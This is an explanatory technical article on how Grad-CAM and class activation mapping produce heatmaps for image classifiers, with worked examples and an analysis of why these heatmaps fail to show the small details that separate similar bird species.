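# Grad-CAM and its failures on fine-grained image classification

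## Heatmaps, image classifiers and the fine-grained problem

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, shows which regions of an image raised a neural network's score for a particular class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, which classify images by passing them through many layers of small learned filters. The method produces a heatmap, a grid of importance values stretched to the size of the image and laid over it as colours, usually with red for strong evidence. Grad-CAM is one of many attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance for a model's output.

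In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM usually puts the heat for "cat" on the cat. Its heatmaps are much less useful when the classes are two similar species of bird. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Finer-CAM* that heatmaps from this family of methods tend to spread over the entire object in such tasks, while the classes differ in small details. The network may still name the right species.

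### From a photograph to a species name

In this example, a network must classify a picture of a perched bird as one of 200 species. The sizes below come from a modified GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from Google. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used this network in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

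Most of the network is a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of learned weights that slides across the image. At every position the layer multiplies the patch under the filter by the weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative result by zero. In the notation of the review *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ gives

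$$a_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^{\top} x_{i,j} + b_k,\ 0),$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch, $w_k$ the filter's weights and $b_k$ the constant. The grid of numbers that one filter outputs is a feature map, also known as a channel. Later layers work on the feature maps of earlier layers instead of on pixels, and pooling layers in between shrink the grids by merging neighbouring values. A single number deep in the network therefore depends on a large area of the photograph. At the last convolutional layer the network of Zhou and colleagues has 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 14 × 14.

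Some of these channels respond to recognisable parts of a bird. Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, took a network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, and found the pixels that most influenced each channel. They compared the centre of those pixels with the part locations that people had marked, and for each part kept the channel that was closest on average. This gave them detectors for the head, body and wings, although the network had not been trained to find parts. The match between channels and parts is loose, though, and they do not expect one channel per part.

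The next step, global average pooling, replaces each feature map with its mean over all positions, so the 1,024 grids become 1,024 numbers. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step as a substitute for the large fully connected layers that networks then had at the end, which were prone to overfitting. Averaging discards location, so a bird in the left corner and the same bird in the right corner produce roughly the same 1,024 numbers. This helps with naming the bird, but finding out which part of the picture mattered requires going back to the grids before averaging.

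The classifier head is the part of the network that turns the last feature maps into a score for each class. In this design it consists of the averaging and one table of weights, with a weight for every pairing of channel and class (204,800 of them for 200 species). The raw score for class $c$, its logit, is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

where $F_k$ is the mean of feature map $k$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for that class. Softmax then turns the 200 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

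$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_d e^{S_d}}.$$

Dividing the probability of one species by that of another cancels the shared denominator and leaves $P_c / P_d = e^{S_c - S_d}$. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and adding five to all 200 logits leaves every probability unchanged. Grad-CAM, however, sums the last feature maps using weights computed from the gradient of a single class's logit.

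### What a heatmap is for, and how to test one

People usually use Grad-CAM heatmaps to catch a model that gets its answers from the wrong evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 pictures that an image search returned for each word. It did well on other pictures from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps led the researchers to a suspicion they could check by other means, and the count of the training pictures supports their conclusion at least as much as the heatmaps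 do.

Such a check is not always available, and a red patch in a sensible place will persuade people whether or not the model used that place. They need to know the heatmap's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computed, rather than how plausible it looks. Researchers test heatmaps in two basic ways, only one of which measures faithfulness at all directly.

One way to test a heatmap is to check whether the heat falls in the right place. Zhou and colleagues did this for birds by drawing a box around the region where the heatmap exceeded a set fraction of its maximum, then comparing it with a box that a person had drawn around the bird. They counted a success when the overlap of the two boxes was at least half of their combined area. Their maps succeeded on 41.0% of the images, compared with 5.5% for chance. The pointing game is a more lenient test, which requires only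 that the hottest point lie inside the annotated object. Both tests reward heat on the bird regardless of which detail the network used to identify the species, and the box test favours heat that covers the whole bird. Both are also unsuitable when the network didn't use the bird at all. If it recognised a species by the reeds behind the bird, an accurate heatmap would fail.

Another way to test a heatmap is to remove the area it highlights and see whether the prediction changes. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score moved for each patch, and compared that ranking with the heatmap's. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that assigns importance to individual pixels. Grad-CAM's agreement was higher but still weak. A common variant, the deletion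 test, removes the hottest pixels first and measures how fast the class's probability falls. Removal tests need no human annotation and come closer to measuring what the model computed. However, a photograph with holes in it is unlike the training images, so the holes themselves may cause part of the fall.

### Classes that differ in small details

Fine-grained classification means telling apart the subclasses of one category, such as species of bird or models of car. Wei, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, describe it as the reverse of ordinary image recognition, because the classes look alike while pose, scale and rotation make pictures of the same class look different. They illustrate this with four species of tern, where one bird in flight looks more like a flying bird of another species than like its own species on the ground.

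The standard test bed is CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the pictures from Flickr, and they note in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert bird watchers. The official split has 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, so a network trains on only about 30 pictures of each species. The annotations make the collection valuable for work on heatmaps. Every image has a box around the bird and the positions of 15 body parts, with a note of whether each part is visible. Each position is the median of five people's clicks. There are also 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of which concern the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part (belly colour alone has 15 options). Researchers can use these annotations to check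 whether a heatmap highlights the wing or the beak, which is a stricter test than checking whether it highlights the bird.

Two other datasets are common in this literature. Stanford Cars, which Krause, Deng and colleagues describe in *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, contains 16,185 images and, in its released form, has 196 classes, typically a make, model and year such as "2012 Tesla Model S". FGVC-Aircraft, which Maji, Rahtu and colleagues describe in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (2013), has 10,000 images of 100 aircraft variants, some so similar that counting the windows may be the best way to tell one Boeing from another. In those cases, unlike in the bird examples, the deciding evidence runs along the whole fuselage, so a heatmap confined to one small spot would be wrong.

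Classifiers have become good at these tasks. Wah and colleagues' own baseline, working from whole photographs, identified 10.3% of the birds; four years later Zhou and colleagues reached 63.0%. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026) lists 88.7% for a method built on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and reports 92.8% for its own model, a vision transformer. Vision transformers, which now dominate the field, use attention to relate patches of the image to one another. In the tests reported in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), however, all the general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures lost accuracy on bird photographs as the categories got finer.

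The high accuracy figures may be somewhat inflated. Caltech, which hosts the bird collection, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test images. Even allowing for that, a classifier that is right almost nine times in ten must be using something that separates the species. When its heatmap highlights the whole bird evenly, the problem is probably in the heatmap.

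### What supports a class, and what separates it from another

A reader of a heatmap may want to know what in the picture supports a class, or what separates that class from a similar one. A small invented example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose a network has just two channels, one that responds to blue plumage and one that responds to a brown bar on the wing. In a given photograph, their average activations are 5 and 1. Species A has a weight of 2 on both channels, while Species B has a weight of 2 on blue plumage and 0 on the wing bar.

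| Channel | Adds to logit of A | Adds to logit of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue plumage | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Brown wing bar | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 2 |

If no other species comes close, softmax gives A about 88% and B about 12%. Blue plumage supplies ten of the twelve points in A's logit, so a heatmap of the evidence for A should mostly highlight the blue body. But the plumage adds nothing to A's lead over B, which comes entirely from the wing bar. Blue plumage is shared evidence, meaning that it raises the logits of several similar classes at once. A heatmap dominated by it explains A's logit correctly but is nearly useless to a birdwatcher who wants to know why the classifier didn't choose B. Zhang and colleagues make this argument about real networks, using two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala.

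Selvaraju and colleagues use a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, and the Grad-CAM heatmap for each class covers that animal and leaves out the other. Presumably the stripes and pointed ears that raise the logit for "tiger cat" do little to raise the one for "boxer", so the region that supports the class also separates it from its rival. Selvaraju and colleagues say that a good explanation should be class-discriminative, which they define as localising the target category in the image. This assumes that the two categories occupy different places. When the categories are two possible species names for one bird, both apply to the same pixels, so Grad-CAM's success on the cat and the dog is little guide to how well it will distinguish similar species.

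People who teach fine distinctions seem to know that learners need to see both what similar classes share and how they differ. Krause and colleagues showed paid workers two similar classes of car, with the common and discriminating parts highlighted, before letting them label cars. A standard Grad-CAM heatmap uses one colour scale for both kinds of parts.

### Three failures that look alike

The complaint that Grad-CAM does not work on birds can refer to any of three things.

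The heatmap may be too coarse to show a single part of an object. A 14 × 14 grid divides the whole photograph into 196 cells, and a small bird's beak can fit inside one of them. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own example, where the heatmap locates the cat but is too coarse to make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

The heatmap may also be nearly the same for two classes. It then has low class sensitivity, which is how much a heatmap changes when we pick another class for the same image. A finer grid would not fix this. In the invented example, even a perfectly sharp heatmap would outline the same blue plumage for species A and species B.

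The heatmap may also be blank or nearly the same colour throughout, so it doesn't even show where the bird is. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero before drawing the map, so a blank map can be a valid result and isn't necessarily caused by a bug.

Computing a second heatmap for the runner-up species takes little extra computation and can help distinguish these failures. If the two maps differ but each is a blob larger than any body part, resolution is the likely problem. If they match and both fall on the bird, shared evidence is the more likely explanation. A person needs to look at the maps, or at least check that they contain some heat, because two blank maps also match perfectly and a similarity score alone would wrongly suggest shared evidence.

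## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Global average pooling discards location before the network computes the logit, so a heatmap method has to recover it. CAM does this by swapping the order of the sums over positions and channels. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks where the sums can't be swapped. On many of the networks people use to classify birds, the two methods produce the same heatmap.

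### Class activation mapping

In the network from the perched-bird example, the logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum of channel means. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions in the grid. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

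The expression in the large brackets has one value for each position. Zhou and colleagues call the grid of these values the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

A position gets a high value if the channels active there have large weights for the class. The average of the map is the class's logit, so the map shows how much each position raised or lowered that logit. Classifiers usually also add a constant, the bias, to each logit, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy. The last step is to stretch the map to the size of the photograph.

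One illustration of CAM uses a photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" covers the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. CAM can therefore give different maps for two classes that apply to the same object, if the evidence for them is in different places.

Swapping the sums works only if the network has nothing between its last feature maps and its logits except an average and one table of weights. AlexNet and VGG, two of the best-known networks of the time, ended in several fully connected layers with nonlinear steps between them, so no single weight linked a channel to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. The share of pictures whose top predicted class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.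 Adding two convolutional layers brought AlexNet's error down to 44.9%. The loss of accuracy is tolerable. The bigger problem is that the heatmap explains the rebuilt network, so someone who wants to know why the original network misclassified a bird gets an explanation of a different network.

Average pooling also affects what the network learns. Zhou and colleagues argue that a channel's mean is highest when the channel responds to every informative part of the object, whereas its maximum depends on only one position. Training with average pooling should therefore push the network to find the whole object. They tested this by training the same GoogLeNet with maximum pooling. It classified about as well (35.6% error, against 35.0% with average pooling), but the boxes drawn from its maps were slightly worse. Its localisation error, the share of pictures for which either the top class or the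 box is wrong, was 57.78%, against 56.40% with average pooling. The difference is small, but if the argument is right, the pooling that makes CAM possible also encourages maps that cover the whole animal, which makes them less useful for finding a small feature such as a wing bar.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

Only some networks have the table of weights, so Grad-CAM instead uses gradients, which are available for any network trained in the usual way. The gradient of a logit with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the logit would change if that number rose slightly.

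The network first classifies the photograph as usual, and the program keeps the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. The user then picks a class, which need not be the one the network chose. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts with a 1 at the logit of that class and a 0 at every other logit. It works backwards until it reaches the stored feature maps. This gives

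$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

for every position of every channel. The calculation starts from the logit and not from the softmax probability, so the scores of the other classes play no part in it.

Selvaraju and colleagues compute the heatmap from the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow the last convolutional layer have no spatial grid. The maps got progressively worse when they used earlier layers, because those layers respond to small local patterns that many classes share. In a 200-layer residual network, they found that the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the layer dimensions changed.

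The next step averages the gradient over all positions, so that each channel has a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

This weight plays the role of $w_k^c$ in CAM. Using it assumes that everything after the feature maps is approximately linear, so that a channel counts for or against the class to the same degree wherever it is active. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the maximum of the gradients but preferred the mean, which they say is less sensitive to noise. The maximum raised the localisation error only from 59.65% to 59.96%, which is weak support for their choice. Draelos and Carin (2020) suspect in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that the averaging came from CAM's pooling step. They show that with some other classifier heads, averaging can highlight places the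 network did not use.

The program then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, and replaces negative values with zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij},\ 0\Big).$$

Replacing negative values with zero is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and the convolutional layers apply the same operation to their own outputs. A negative value means that the channels active at that position lower the logit on balance. Selvaraju and colleagues want to show only what supports the class, and they expect negative positions to belong to other objects in the picture. Leaving out the ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%, so this step matters far more than the choice between mean and maximum. Their reasoning suits a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the negative positions for "cat" may well be on the dog, but in a photograph of one bird, a negative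 position can be on the bird itself and may be a marking that counts against the species.

Two display steps remain. Bilinear interpolation stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph by blending neighbouring values, which makes the heatmap look smooth but adds no detail. (For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the stretched map by a pixel-level gradient map, a combination they call Guided Grad-CAM.) Normalisation then rescales the values to between 0 and 1, so that the colours cover the full range from blue to red whatever the size of the original numbers.

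Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that this is about a tenth of the computation needed by methods that classify many altered copies of the picture. Grad-CAM can also start from any number that the network computes from the feature maps, not just a class score, as long as that number has a gradient. This let them apply it to networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. In one example, a network was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The heatmap for the answer "red" fell on the lower part of the hydrant, and the one for "yellow" fell on the cap.

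### Why the two methods often give the same map

Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM reproduces CAM on the networks for which CAM was designed. The proof is short. Suppose the classifier head consists of global average pooling and one linear layer, with a bias $b_c$ for each class:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Each value $A^k_{ij}$ appears in this formula once, multiplied by $w_k^c/Z$. Its gradient is therefore

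$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z},$$

which is the same at every position. The average of $Z$ identical numbers is that number, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. Putting this into the formula for the heatmap gives

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij},\ 0\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\max\big(M^c_{ij},\ 0\big).$$

The factor $1/Z$ is positive, so it can move outside the maximum, and normalising the map cancels it. The result is CAM with its negative values set to zero.

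This case is common. Draelos and Carin list the ResNet family, which includes ResNet-50, among the networks with such a head, along with the GoogLeNet and DenseNet families. On these networks the gradient adds no information beyond the table of weights, and averaging it has no effect because it is the same at every position. One forward pass is therefore enough to draw the heatmaps for all 200 species. Averaging the gradients can't be the reason a heatmap from a standard ResNet-50 is misleading about a bird.

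Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked the equality numerically. They computed both maps for eight chest X-rays, using a DenseNet they had trained to detect 14 kinds of finding. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by the number of positions, the two maps differed by at most $1.53 \times 10^{-5}$. This is about one part in two million of the highest value in the map, 31.25, and is what rounding would produce. Eight images are enough here because the equality follows from the algebra, so the test only needs to show that the software computes it correctly.

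They also point out a consequence. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM values for such a network add up to the logit minus its bias:

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = S_c - b_c.$$

Chapagai and colleagues therefore describe the map as a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score rather than an independent measurement of the decision. The heatmap is computed from the same feature maps and weights as the score. The location of the evidence could still be informative, since the same total can be distributed across the image in different ways. They tested this by measuring how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest and adding that measure to a detector that uses the model's confidence to flag wrong predictions. The addition never raised the detector's performance by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's confident mistakes also rested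 on evidence inside the chest.

The equality doesn't extend to every image classifier. The proof does not apply to the vision transformer in the same study, because that model predicts from a separate summary vector instead of an average over positions.

### A worked example

A grid of 2 × 2 positions and two channels is enough to follow the whole calculation. Suppose one channel responds to blue plumage and the other to a wing bar, and that the species in question is blue and has no wing bar. The feature maps are

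$$A^{\text{blue}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\text{bar}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights for the species are 2 for blue plumage and −1 for the wing bar, and there is no bias. The channel means are 1.5 and 1, so the logit is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. There are four positions, so the Grad-CAM weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and −1/4 = −0.25. The top right position, for example, gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

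| Position | Blue plumage | Wing bar | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.375 |

Before the ReLU, the map's values sum to 2, which is the logit. CAM would give the same pattern with values four times as large.

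The ReLU sets the −0.75 at the bottom left to zero. That position had the strongest sign of a wing bar, which was the main evidence against the species. In the finished heatmap it has the same colour as the bottom right, where neither channel responded. Without the negative value, the map adds up to 2.75 and overstates the evidence for the class.

To see what the ReLU removed, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and repeat the calculation. In this example, the reversed map is 0.75 at the bottom left and zero everywhere else. The wing bar also lowered the top-right value by 0.25, but neither map shows this because blue plumage outweighed it there.

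Normalisation removes the scale, so if all the class weights were ten times as large, the logit would be 20 instead of 2 but the heatmap would not change. Combined with the ReLU, this can make weak support look strong. Suppose the weight for the wing bar is −4 instead of −1. The logit falls to 3 − 4 = −1, and the map before the ReLU has 2 at the top left, −3 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. The finished heatmap still has a bright red patch at the top left, although the evidence against the species outweighs the evidence for it.

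Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat and changed its pixels imperceptibly until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" dropped from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$, which puts its logit about 46 below that of "airliner". The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which it is in the sense that the maps still highlighted the animals. But it also means that a heatmap can look convincing for a class that the network has all but ruled out. A birdwatcher who asks for the heatmap of an unlikely species can't tell from the colours that the network gave it a low probability.

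### The original results and what they measured

The first evidence for Grad-CAM came mainly from tests of whether the heat falls on the right object. The main one was the box test, which Selvaraju and colleagues ran on the ImageNet validation pictures with a threshold of 15% of the heatmap's maximum. On this test Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for an older method that uses the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel. (The tests of individual steps gave Grad-CAM 59.65% because they used one crop of each picture instead of ten.)

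Grad-CAM's small advantage over CAM is probably weak evidence about the heatmaps. CAM's 57.20% is the figure Zhou and colleagues reported for their rebuilt VGG, whereas Grad-CAM ran on an unmodified VGG-16. Localisation counts as wrong whenever the class is wrong, and the rebuilding had raised the classification error by 2.2 percentage points, which alone could account for the 0.69-point gap. This scoring rule also means that a large part of every figure reflects misclassification rather than badly placed heat. The comparison does show that Grad-CAM can match CAM without rebuilding and retraining the network, which was the practical reason to prefer it.

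The other test was a version of the pointing game on COCO, a collection of photographs that typically contain several objects. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), which passes a probability backwards through the network to find the responsible regions. The pointing game normally measures the share of heatmaps whose hottest point lies on the object, but Selvaraju and colleagues also counted it as a success when a method rejected a class that was absent from the picture. They drew a map for each of the network's five most likely classes, and a method could reject a class if the highest value in that class's map was below a threshold.

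The change was reasonable, since the usual pointing game never penalises a method for highlighting a zebra when asked about a bird that isn't in the image. However, the threshold makes sense only before normalisation, because afterwards every nonzero map has a maximum of 1. Part of Grad-CAM's success in this test therefore came from information that normalisation removes from the coloured heatmap.

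Both tests measure how well a heatmap locates whole objects. They don't measure whether it highlights the details that distinguish similar classes, so a method that gave every bird species the same heatmap could do well on both.

Selvaraju and colleagues' experiments show that a heatmap can score well on localisation without distinguishing classes well. When they replaced each gradient with its absolute value, which ignores whether a feature counts for or against the class, the localisation error fell from the published method's 59.65% to 58.19%. The maps looked somewhat worse, and they explain that the test does not fully capture differences between classes because most ImageNet pictures contain only one class. Another variant, which let only positive gradients through during the backward pass, lowered the error to 59.14%, but its maps became less specific to the class.

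Locating the whole bird can still improve classification. Zhou and colleagues cropped the photographs in CUB-200-2011 to the boxes that CAM produced and trained a classifier on the crops. Its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% for boxes drawn by people. The heatmap only located the bird, so the classifier still had to find the details that identified the species.

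## Why the heatmap is too coarse to show small parts

Grad-CAM computes its heatmap on the grid of the last convolutional layer, which is much smaller than the photograph. ResNet-50 normally takes pictures 224 pixels wide and halves the width of its grid five times, which leaves 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. VGG-16 halves the width four times before its last convolutional layer, which leaves 14 × 14 cells of 16 × 16 pixels. It halves the width again after that layer, and *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) lists the VGG-16 heatmap as 7 × 7 because the paper uses the feature maps after this fifth halving.

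Suppose a bird is 112 pixels wide in the picture and its beak is 15 pixels long. On the ResNet-50 grid, the bird spans 3.5 cells and the beak less than half a cell. Even if the beak were also 15 pixels deep, it would fill only 22% of its cell, and the rest would be face or background. The beak and the eye may well share a cell, in which case the heatmap has one value for both.

| Feature maps | Grid | Pixels per cell | Bird, in cells | Beak, in cells |
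|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last layer | 7 × 7 | 32 | 3.5 | 0.47 |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 14 × 14 | 16 | 7 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, last layer, picture enlarged to 448 pixels | 14 × 14 | 32 | 7 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, two stages earlier | 28 × 28 | 8 | 14 | 1.9 |

### A cell depends on more than the pixels under it

The receptive field of a cell is the area of the image that can affect its value. A 3 × 3 filter extends this area by one grid step on each side, and each time the network halves the grid, a step covers twice as many pixels. In VGG-16, the receptive field is 14 pixels wide after four convolutional layers, 40 after seven, 92 after ten and 196 after all thirteen. A cell in the last layer can therefore depend on most of the image. The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives more than 400 pixels, which is wider than the image.

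Pixels near the middle of a cell's receptive field usually affect the cell more than pixels at the edge, because they reach it by many more paths through the network. This is presumably why the heat for "cat" falls on the cat. But heat on the cell over the beak doesn't prove that the beak's pixels mattered, because the evidence could have come from the throat or the eye stripe in the next cell. Finding out would require covering the beak and running the network again.

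### What upsampling adds

The heatmap looks much more detailed than 49 numbers because bilinear interpolation fills in the rest. A pixel a fraction $t$ of the way between the centres of two neighbouring cells with values $a$ and $b$ gets $(1-t)a + tb$, and the program does this both horizontally and vertically. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that a 7 × 7 map has 1,024 times fewer values than a 224 × 224 picture, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in the heatmap.

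If one cell has the value 1 and its neighbours have 0, interpolation produces a smooth mound 64 pixels across, more than half the width of the example bird. The mound has the same shape whether the evidence was the beak, the eye or the whole face, so the smooth edges of a Grad-CAM blob don't show where the evidence ends. The mound's peak is always at the centre of the cell, which can be up to 16 pixels from the evidence along each axis, more than the length of the beak.

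In *F-CAM*, Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2022) measured this loss separately from any fault in the classifier. They shrank hand-drawn, pixel-level outlines of objects by factors of up to 32, enlarged them again with bilinear interpolation and compared them with the originals. The shrunken outline stands in for a heatmap that is perfect except for its resolution. It still failed to reproduce the object, and they call the low resolution a major bottleneck. They tested whole objects, so the loss would presumably be worse for a small part such as a beak.

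Selvaraju and colleagues' heatmap for "tiger cat" was also too coarse to show the stripes and ears, so they used pixel-level gradients to bring out these details (Guided Grad-CAM). Later researchers have mostly tried to make the class heatmap itself finer.

### Larger pictures

The simplest remedy is to give the network a larger picture. At 448 × 448 pixels, ResNet-50 produces a 14 × 14 grid. Each cell is still 32 pixels wide, but the beak is now 30 pixels long, nearly the width of a cell. The receptive field also covers a smaller share of the bird, so a hot cell is better evidence about what lies under it. The picture has four times as many pixels, so the convolutional layers need about four times the computation.

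The CAMERAS method of Jalwana and colleagues enlarges the picture in seven steps to about 1,000 pixels, because they saw little improvement beyond that size. It discards any copy that changes the network's prediction. It resizes the last layer's feature maps and gradients for each remaining copy to the original 224 pixels, then averages the maps and the gradients separately over the copies. Finally, it multiplies the two averages position by position and adds up the channels.

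They tested it with the pointing game. On COCO, with ResNet-50, the score rose from 57.3% for Grad-CAM to 69.9%. On the harder images, where the object is small and has other objects around it, it rose from 52.3% to 66.4%. VGG-16 improved only from 54.2% to 55.4% on COCO, and its score fell slightly, from 86.6% to 86.2%, on PASCAL VOC, another collection of everyday photographs. In a standard ResNet-50 the gradient is the same at every position, so the improvement there must come from the enlarged copies, not from multiplying position by position.

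Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger copies can only make the map more accurate, because interpolation from a finer grid loses less. This accounts for the error from stretching the grid, but not for the possibility that filters trained on birds of one size respond differently to a bird more than four times as wide. Discarding the copies that change the prediction helps somewhat, but the network can reach the same answer from different details, and the average then doesn't describe any single run. This objection doesn't apply to a classifier trained at 448 pixels.

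### Earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, and using them needs no change to the picture. In ResNet-50, the grid two stages before the end is 28 × 28, and the beak covers about two cells, but Grad-CAM works badly there. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) ran the pointing game on PASCAL VOC with heatmaps from different depths of ResNet-50. At most layers before the last, Grad-CAM scored below 69.6%, the score for always pointing at the centre of the picture.

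Heatmaps from earlier layers can highlight the background as well as the bird. One explanation is that Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, and channels in earlier layers respond to unspecific patterns such as edges and textures. A channel that responds to a light stripe next to a dark one might respond to both a wing bar and a twig. If the channel gets a high weight because of the wing bar, the heatmap highlights the twig too. This is less of a problem in the last layer, because fewer channels there respond to both birds and twigs.

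Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, attributed more of the problem to the gradients. A ReLU passes a gradient on if its input is above zero and blocks it otherwise, and over many layers this switching makes the gradient noisy. They found that the channel weights in an earlier layer of ResNet-50 were noisier and more nearly equal than in the last layer, so Grad-CAM could no longer pick out the useful channels. Their method instead gets its weights by working backwards from the output, dividing the class score among the values in each layer according to how much each contributed.

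To compare the methods, Lee and colleagues kept the hottest half of each picture's pixels, masked the rest, and recorded the average percentage by which the class's probability fell, so a lower figure is better. On ResNet-50, the figure rose from 23.1 at the last layer to 74.9 at the 28 × 28 layer for Grad-CAM, but only from 21.5 to 39.0 for Relevance-CAM. So the earlier layer contained information about the class that Grad-CAM had missed, though Relevance-CAM's map was still worse there than at the last layer. On VGG-16, an earlier layer gave 72.3 even with Relevance-CAM's weights, and Lee and colleagues conclude that this network's intermediate layers do not extract class-specific features well enough.

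Both explanations seem to be right, though how much each contributes depends on the network. Lee and colleagues show that early layers can separate a zebra from an elephant, which differ in almost every patch of skin. This is weak evidence that early layers could separate two sparrow species, which share most of their textures.

### A weight for every position

LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, developed to locate objects more precisely, drops the averaging. Each position of each channel keeps its own gradient as its weight, with negative gradients set to zero:

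$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(\sum_k \max\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\ 0\Big)\, A^k_{ij},\ 0\Big).$$

Suppose the stripe channel has a grid of just two positions, the wing bar and the twig, with an activation of 4 at each. The gradient is 0.5 at the wing bar and 0 at the twig. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and gives both positions a heat of 1. LayerCAM gives the wing bar 2 and the twig 0.

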